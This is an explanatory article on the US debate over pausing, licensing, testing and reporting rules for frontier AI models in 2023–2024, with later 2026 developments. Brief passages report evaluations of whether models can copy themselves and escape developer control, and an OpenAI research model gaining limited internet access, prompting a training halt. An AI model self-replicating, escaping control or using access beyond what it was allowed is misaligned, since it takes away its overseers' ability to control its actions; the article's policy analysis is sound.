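# The US debate over mandatory safety testing and slowdown proposals for frontier AI, 2023–2024

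## The systems, the proposals and the people involved

In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers, technology executives and researchers in the United States argued over what government should require of the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some wanted those companies to pause their work. Others wanted them to obtain a permit, test their models for dangerous abilities, or tell the government what they were building. Many thought the companies' own promises were enough for the time being. Congress passed no law on the question in those two years. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

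The debate concerned a small class of AI systems and harms on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. California legislators addressed algorithmic discrimination and faked images in other bills. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said of this division that "You can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

### How AI reached Congress

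OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Reuters' *As ChatGPT's popularity explodes, U.S. lawmakers take an interest* (2023). (LexisNexis, citing the New York Times, gave a figure of more than 30 million.) In January 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met several Democratic lawmakers at the Capitol, including Senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal. Wyden pressed him on discrimination in housing and jobs. One congressional aide told Reuters that the constituents raising concerns were mainly educators worried about cheating. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, wrote that he was both excited and "freaked out" by AI, and introduced a resolution, drafted by ChatGPT, urging Congress to pay attention to AI. This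 early coverage hardly mentioned catastrophic accidents or loss of human control.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score on a simulated bar exam as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers; the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* observes that this was perhaps GPT-4's most widely publicized result. The 90th-percentile figure was too high. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarized in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys, and much lower on the written parts. Even so, the raw scores show a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training details, including how much computing it had used, citing competition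 and safety.

### Frontier models

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) added danger to the definition, describing frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

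A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, computers work through an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. *Fine-tuning* trains the resulting model further, for example to follow instructions or handle legal documents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the computation of pre-training. The highest share Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

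The way a developer releases a model determines who can fine-tune it. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters to itself and let customers use the model over the internet. An *open-weight model*, often loosely called open source, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. In March researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggests that such imitations fall short of the original. Anderljung and colleagues regarded open release as a public good in general, because it lowers costs and lets academics examine large models, but they thought developers might have to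 hold back the most capable ones.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure. Testers define the behavior that worries them and then try to draw it out of the model. Before GPT-4's release, for example, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which examined whether the model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In preliminary experiments, the center found the model ineffective at this, but it tested a version that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and a later user might fine-tune it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger, so Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk. They described the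 methods of 2023 as immature, mostly custom-made and dependent on the tester's judgment.

### Training compute

A company needs to know before it starts work whether a rule will apply to it, and test results come too late for that. Several rules of the period therefore set their thresholds by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

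There are two main ways to count it, which the research group Epoch AI sets out in *Estimation*, a guide to its database. The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word fragments ("tokens") that the model processes in training. The factor of six arises because each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

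The second way uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they reached, typically 30 to 50 percent. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at top speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At 40 percent of top speed, 25,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

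President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10²⁵, both below the American threshold. The GPT-4 figure rests on secondhand reporting, and the group's guide puts it in the least certain class of estimate, for which the true value could plausibly be about 31 times higher or lower. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in the group's data with an estimate above 10²⁶. The US debate was therefore mostly about rules for models that no company had yet released.

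Compute is used because it predicts some things well. While building GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to much smaller models, where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is its training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, even though the small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI also found that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks error, error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should generally not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, was more skeptical by 2024 and questioned whether compute was a useful proxy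 for risk.

Experts also disagree about what to include when counting training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that developers leave out abandoned versions of a model and calculations repeated only to save memory. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a harder case because the small model's own training may take little compute. Epoch AI lists distillation among the uses of compute that existing measures miss. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would address this by adding the large model's compute to the small one's total.

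### Five different policies

People who called for AI "regulation" in these years could mean quite different things.

| Policy | What a developer must do | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training models above a stated level | The companies themselves, or an agency that tracks large training runs | Public criticism if the pause is voluntary; legal penalties if it is law |
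| Licensing | Get a permit before building or releasing certain models | A government agency, in advance | Refusal or loss of the permit |
| Mandatory testing | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results | The developer, an outside auditor or an agency, depending on the law | Fines, lawsuits or an order to stop |
| Mandatory reporting | Tell the government about large training runs, security and test results | The agency that receives the reports | Penalties for missing or false reports |
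| Voluntary commitments | Keep its own public promises | The company, and any outsiders it invites | Loss of reputation; no legal penalty designed for the purpose |

An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. Companies could agree to a pause among themselves, but only a government able to find large training runs could enforce it. *Keep the Future Human* outlines how that might work in the United States. The executive branch would order companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and companies would register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP with a federal agency. The order would also cover foreign companies that do business in the country or use chips made there.

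Licensing, which Altman endorsed before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, requires a developer to satisfy an agency before going ahead, much as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a license to release a model from a license to develop one, which is rarer in other industries. They cite precedents in the rules for experimental aircraft and for dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the federal government and submit to inspections. They consider licensing development because thieves can steal a model before its release. They thought licensing justified only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the systems of 2023.

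SB 1047 took the mandatory testing approach, under which a developer needs no permit. The developer decides for itself whether to proceed, and the authorities intervene if it skipped the tests or ignored the results. Such laws can differ considerably in practice, depending on whether the developer assesses its own models and whether the state can sue before anyone is harmed.

Biden's executive order addressed frontier models mainly by requiring companies to report information to the government. This is easily mistaken for a testing requirement because the reports may include test results, but a duty to report does not by itself oblige a company to run any particular test, and a company that reports an alarming result has complied. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 did include internal and external testing before release, but relied on each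 company to keep its word. Anderljung and colleagues expected such self-regulation to be insufficient for frontier models, though useful as groundwork for later rules.

A single law can combine several of these. A license, for instance, would normally come with duties to test and report.

### Who could act

In 2023 and 2024, Democrats and the independents who sided with them controlled the US Senate by 51 seats to 49, and Republicans narrowly controlled the House of Representatives, so a federal statute needed votes from both parties. Congress held many hearings on AI in 2023, but by July 2024, Goldman reported, it had mostly given up on acting before the November elections. President Biden could ask companies for promises and direct federal agencies under existing laws. His successor could revoke his orders, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

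Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats in the California Assembly and 32 of the 40 in the state Senate, and Governor Newsom is also a Democrat. Republicans could neither pass nor block a bill on their own, so the fate of SB 1047 depended on whether Democrats agreed with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state.

The main events, in order:

- **March 22, 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the open letter calling for a pause.
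- **May 16, 2023:** Altman testifies before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- **July 21, 2023:** Seven companies announce voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **February 7, 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **May 21, 2024:** The California Senate passes the bill, 32 to 1.
- **August 15, 2024:** An Assembly committee approves the bill with substantial amendments.
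- **August 28, 2024:** The Assembly passes the amended bill, and the Senate agrees to the changes the next day.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes it.
- **November 5, 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election, and Republicans win the Senate.
- **December 17, 2024:** A bipartisan House task force publishes its report on AI.

### The camps

Both parties and every part of the industry were divided. Supporters of a pause, including the Future of Life Institute and many AI researchers, wanted companies to stop training stronger models until they could show that those models were safe. Supporters of federal licensing included Altman in 2023 and Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The Biden administration and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, preferred to start with reporting and voluntary testing. Wiener and his allies, including the AI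 pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the youth group Encode Justice, wanted state law to require testing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld its support from SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. It proposed instead that companies write their own safety plans and face liability in court for those plans if a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, backed it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it, though a large majority of the party's state senators supported it. Goldman noted in July that some of the opponents were companies and AI leaders who had earlier called for regulation.

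## The case for pausing or slowing development

The call for a pause came before licensing or testing had a prominent sponsor in Washington. The open letter that began the argument, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached the press a week later, when Fortune published *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). By May 5 the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023).

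### The argument of the letter

The letter opens with the premise that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence pose profound risks to society and require equally serious planning. The institute saw no such planning. It described the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also thought the danger was close because current models were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in the model.

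The institute then asked four questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. It objected partly to who was making the decisions, writing, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." It held that developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the more confident they should have to be. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power used for them, and the institute replied, "That point is now."

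"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could continue to sell and improve their existing models.

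The proposed pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" didn't specify how to measure power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what the phrase covered, as Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported. The Future of Life Institute answered that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation. That rule is workable in principle, but in March 2023 OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's training compute secret, so its competitors could only have guessed at a threshold based on GPT-4.

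During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." Developers were also to help policymakers set up new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, certify models, label synthetic media, and settle who pays for harm caused by AI. The Future of Life Institute conceded that this would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would build the political will for it. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison only partly holds, because those scientists were mostly academics without competing products to sell.

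Several of the best-known signers did not expect a pause. Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" and had wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023). Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed partly to alert the public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told senators that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally." He wanted companies to have good evidence of safety before releasing models to 100 million people or more, but was less sure that training had to stop. The letter was more effective as a warning than as a policy proposal. No leading laboratory announced that it would comply, and in December 2023 Google presented Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4.

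### Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article published on March 29, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing but that the institute had understated the danger. He worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people, and thought a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. He believed that making such a system safe could take decades and that a first failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

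He therefore wanted the halt to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban, even in a country outside the agreement and at some risk of nuclear war. This may seem proportionate to readers who share his near-certainty of catastrophe, but the risk of war could outweigh the benefit for anyone who thinks catastrophe much less likely. The institute's letter proposed a six-month pause and none of these measures, so opponents who treated it and the enforced global ban as one proposal addressed only one of the two.

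The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023, is a single sentence that calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It does not request a pause or any other policy. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The Future of Life Institute had checked signatures less carefully in March, when pranksters added false names to its own list of signatories.

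| Document | What it asked for | Business leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4's level | Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX, Twitter); Steve Wozniak (co-founder of Apple); Emad Mostaque (Stability AI); Evan Sharp (co-founder of Pinterest) |
| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | An indefinite, worldwide halt, enforced by states | None; he wrote it alone |
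| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk; no specific policy | Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind); Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI); Emad Mostaque |

Mostaque, Bengio and Russell signed both the pause letter and the May statement on extinction risk. Others accepted the warning about extinction but opposed a pause. Fortune listed Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton among the critics of a pause, yet both signed the May statement, as did Representative Ted Lieu. A signature on that statement is therefore poor evidence that someone favored stopping development.

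Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year he signed the pause letter. Two of his co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the extinction statement. The company later trained the record-setting Grok-3. Musk's conduct fits his remark that he never expected the pause to happen, but it also gave critics reason to doubt his motives.

### The response in Congress

Republicans gave the letter a mixed reception. Representative Brian Mast of Florida agreed with Musk's wish to "put the brakes on," Fox News reported on March 30. Representative Victoria Spartz of Indiana was more worried about who owns Americans' data, and Representative Marcus Molinaro of New York hoped for agreement on "appropriate guardrails."

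Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, opposed a pause at an April 19 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to the committee's transcript, he said that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead." Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said, "There is not going to be a pause." Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. Fox News concluded from the hearing that Washington had "largely ignored" the idea of a pause and preferred to look for regulations.

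The proposed pause came up again on May 16, at the Senate hearing where Altman endorsed licensing. *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Josh Hawley asking each witness whether the signers were right. Altman answered that "the frame of the letter is wrong." He said models should have to pass audits and safety standards, and that a pause of fixed length would leave everyone wondering whether to stop for another six months. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. By its own account, then, the company the letter was mainly aimed at was already doing roughly what the signers had asked. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley suggested to her that a pause might help with writing safety standards, but he did not endorse one and turned to his own preference, a right for injured people to sue.

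The two Democrats who spoke about a pause opposed it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said, "The world won't wait." He wanted safeguards but would be "very, very worried" about a "flat stop sign." Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "There will be no pause," reasoning that no body existed to enforce one. Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic.

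No major bill in Congress in 2023 or 2024 would have imposed a general pause on training frontier models. Lawmakers who wanted binding rules worked on licensing, reporting and testing. Opposition to a pause was one of the few positions in the debate that leading members of both parties shared.

### Objections and replies

Opponents doubted that anyone could verify a pause. Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that brokering an international agreement that outsiders could check would be "close to impossible." His objection is much weaker against a pause inside the United States. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that only a "very small pool of actors" could train frontier models, and doing so takes a lot of equipment. Under Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a training run of GPT-4's estimated size would occupy 25,000 Nvidia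 A100 chips for about eleven weeks.

Matheny proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large training runs, and that federal contracts require cloud providers to identify their customers. An agency with that information could have enforced a domestic pause reasonably well, but it would not have learned what China was doing. Matheny thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to fix their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models.

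Opponents of a pause objected that rivals would catch up. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, asked at the same hearing what would be different "in five months and 29 days" apart from a lost advantage. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, expected that a pause would make the United States lose both its technical lead and its influence over the ethics of AI. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins a race to build a system that can't be controlled.

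The first answer is plausible, but if six months is too short for a determined rival to close the gap, it is probably also too short for companies and governments to write safety protocols, found new agencies and build an auditing industry. The institute itself said this work would take longer, and a halt long enough to finish it would give rivals more time. The second answer depends on how likely one thinks the next models are to be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky, who thought it nearly certain, could avoid giving rivals time only by including every country in the halt, which again raises the difficulty of verifying compliance.

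Some critics were more concerned with competition between companies than between countries. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that a halt at GPT-4's level would in practice stop OpenAI while others improved their products, including organizations whose staff had signed the letter. This fairly describes the short-term effect, but the limit would also have bound those competitors once they reached GPT-4's level. The Future of Life Institute believed that laboratories would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure on all of them.

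A more technical objection concerns stored-up computing power, often called a *compute overhang*. During a pause, chipmakers would keep producing chips and companies could keep buying them. If the largest training run a company can afford grows by a factor of g each year, the first run after a halt of t years could be gᵗ times as large as the last run before it. If g is 4, a six-month pause would allow a doubling, and a three-year pause a 64-fold jump. Researchers would lose the chance to study the models in between for early signs of trouble. Better algorithms, developed on smaller models during the pause, would make the jump larger still.

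This is a minor problem for the pause the institute requested, since a doubling of training compute is less than the estimated difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It is serious for a halt of several years, and the usual reply is that a government strong enough to impose a ceiling could also raise it in steps. Yudkowsky's plan addresses the stockpile by closing the large clusters. Under a milder scheme, companies would still have good reason to buy chips, because they need the same hardware to run existing models for customers.

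Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) noted that the letter had divided AI's critics as well as the industry. The sharpest criticism from within AI research came from people whose work the institute had cited. The letter's first reference is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. Two days after the letter became public, the four replied that they agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted them as saying that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype."

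The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and attributed the real harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." It called for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. It also objected to the source of the letter, which it called a "longtermist organization" with a vision of enhanced posthumans colonizing space (reproduced in Axbom 2023). Longtermists give great weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

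The Future of Life Institute denied ignoring present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among its concerns, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. Audits, liability and labels for synthetic media would address both present harms and catastrophic risks. There is little sign that talk of catastrophe crowded out other subjects in Congress, at least in the first months. At the May hearing, Hawley's list of dangers consisted of lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to elections. Marcus said near the end that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk." The risk of distraction was greater with SB 1047, which left other harms to separate bills.

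### Pauses and pause bills in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not competitors did. The Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei had signed in 2023, criticized the company for this in November 2026, when it organized a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The reversal supports an argument both sides made in 2023, that competition makes one company's promise a weak basis for a pause. The institute therefore wanted every laboratory to stop together, while Booker expected that none would.

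In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes the changes made since the halt. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

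This was close to what Altman had described to Hawley in 2023, when he said he expected times when "we really do need to take a pause" over something the company did not understand. It shows that a leading developer can stop its largest projects at short notice, make useful changes, and resume them, which answers part of Sankar's question about what a pause is for. But the pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI decided when to start and end it. A six-month pause across the whole industry would cost far more and would need someone to check it, and neither company's experience settles whether that could work.

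In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the kind of bill Congress had lacked in 2023 and 2024. It would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing models. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

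A more moderate draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by then. Public Citizen and other nonprofits had meanwhile sued in San Francisco for an order blocking further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

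## The case for federal licensing of the most powerful models

The senators who rejected a pause on May 16, 2023, were more receptive to a federal license for the most powerful models. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing, which Blumenthal called the first in a series to write the rules for AI. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the senators spent much of the nearly three-hour hearing on elections, jobs, copyright and privacy. Licensing came up mostly when a senator pressed the witnesses on what Congress should do. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them."

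### What the witnesses proposed

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would adopt if they ruled for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities," with the power to revoke licenses. He would then set safety standards requiring models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he would require experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether a model met the standards.

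Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Registration can involve little more than reporting, so a law much weaker than licensing would have satisfied the written request.

Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licenses for far more powerful systems than those of 2023. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him where the law should draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents and persuading people or influencing their behavior. The persuasion test would probably have covered existing chatbots, since Marcus had already told the senators about research in which opinionated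 language models changed their users' views. A list of capabilities also works better for licensing a model's release than its development, since test results come only after training.

Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any mass release. The developer would submit a safety case arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. He also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall products after release, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. He thought the risks were numerous enough to need a Cabinet-level organization, and perhaps an international agency as well. Altman agreed that the rules needed international reach and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

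Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules for the technology itself. The government would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects, including any bias. This works well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because regulators know who the bank is and which decisions to examine. It works less well for the harms that most worried Altman. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Requiring impact assessments also would not stop someone from using a model to design a weapon, because that person would ignore the requirement.

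### What the senators said about an agency

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, supported licensing most firmly. He compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license, and he wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress." He thought developers would take more care if the agency could put them out of business. Altman and Marcus agreed with him. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency, though she conceded that some AI tools might need a license.

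Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that an agency was "absolutely" necessary. He had sponsored a bill for a digital commission and planned to reintroduce it. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and he got Montgomery to concede that she could imagine the need for a specialized AI agency. Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency" but doubted that Congress could respond with enough speed or expertise. He also noted that it would have no power over AI from abroad.

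Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was warier. He told the witnesses that if regulators lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them." Hawley, the main skeptic, said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was itself a powerful tool. Opinion did not follow party lines, since Hawley and the idea's firmest supporter were both Republicans.

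### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Less than four months later, Hawley joined Blumenthal in announcing a licensing plan, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The text, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, is a short five-part outline that lacks the detail of a bill.

Under the first part, an independent oversight body would run the licensing system. Developers would have to register with it if they were building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators had combined Altman's approach with IBM's and gone further than Altman, who did not think the models of 2023 needed a license.

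To qualify for a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and the senators considered letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The framework did not specify what should happen when a model did badly in its tests, so a developer might have kept its license by running a good testing program, whatever the results. Altman's plan would have barred the developer from releasing such a model.

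The second part dealt with liability. The oversight body could act against companies whose models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. Injured people could also sue directly, as Hawley had wanted in May. *Oversight of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, noted that this would let citizens assert their own rights but could bring many lawsuits.

The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and several senators at the May hearing blamed it for the harms of social media. It was unclear whether the provision covered chatbots. Marcus distinguished between reproducing content and generating it, and Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection. The change would therefore mainly have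 resolved a legal uncertainty, rather than removed an immunity that AI companies were relying on.

The other three parts covered export controls, transparency and consumer protection. Developers would disclose information about their training data and their models' limitations, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents. People would have a right to human review of decisions made with AI.

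Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had published its own licensing proposal on May 25, 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, also wanted a new agency to license the developers of the most capable models, who would give notice of large training runs and test their models before release. He proposed licensing the data centers that ran those models too, which would have given the government a second point of control. Microsoft would have relied mainly on existing laws for applications built on the models, whereas the two senators also wanted licenses for high-risk uses.

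### Why a license instead of a duty to report

For supporters, the main advantage of a license over a reporting duty like the one Biden imposed in October 2023 is that someone outside the company must approve a model before its release. If a test shows that a model can help make a biological weapon, an agency that receives only a report has to find another legal power to stop the release. If the developer publishes the model's parameters in the meantime, nobody can recall them.

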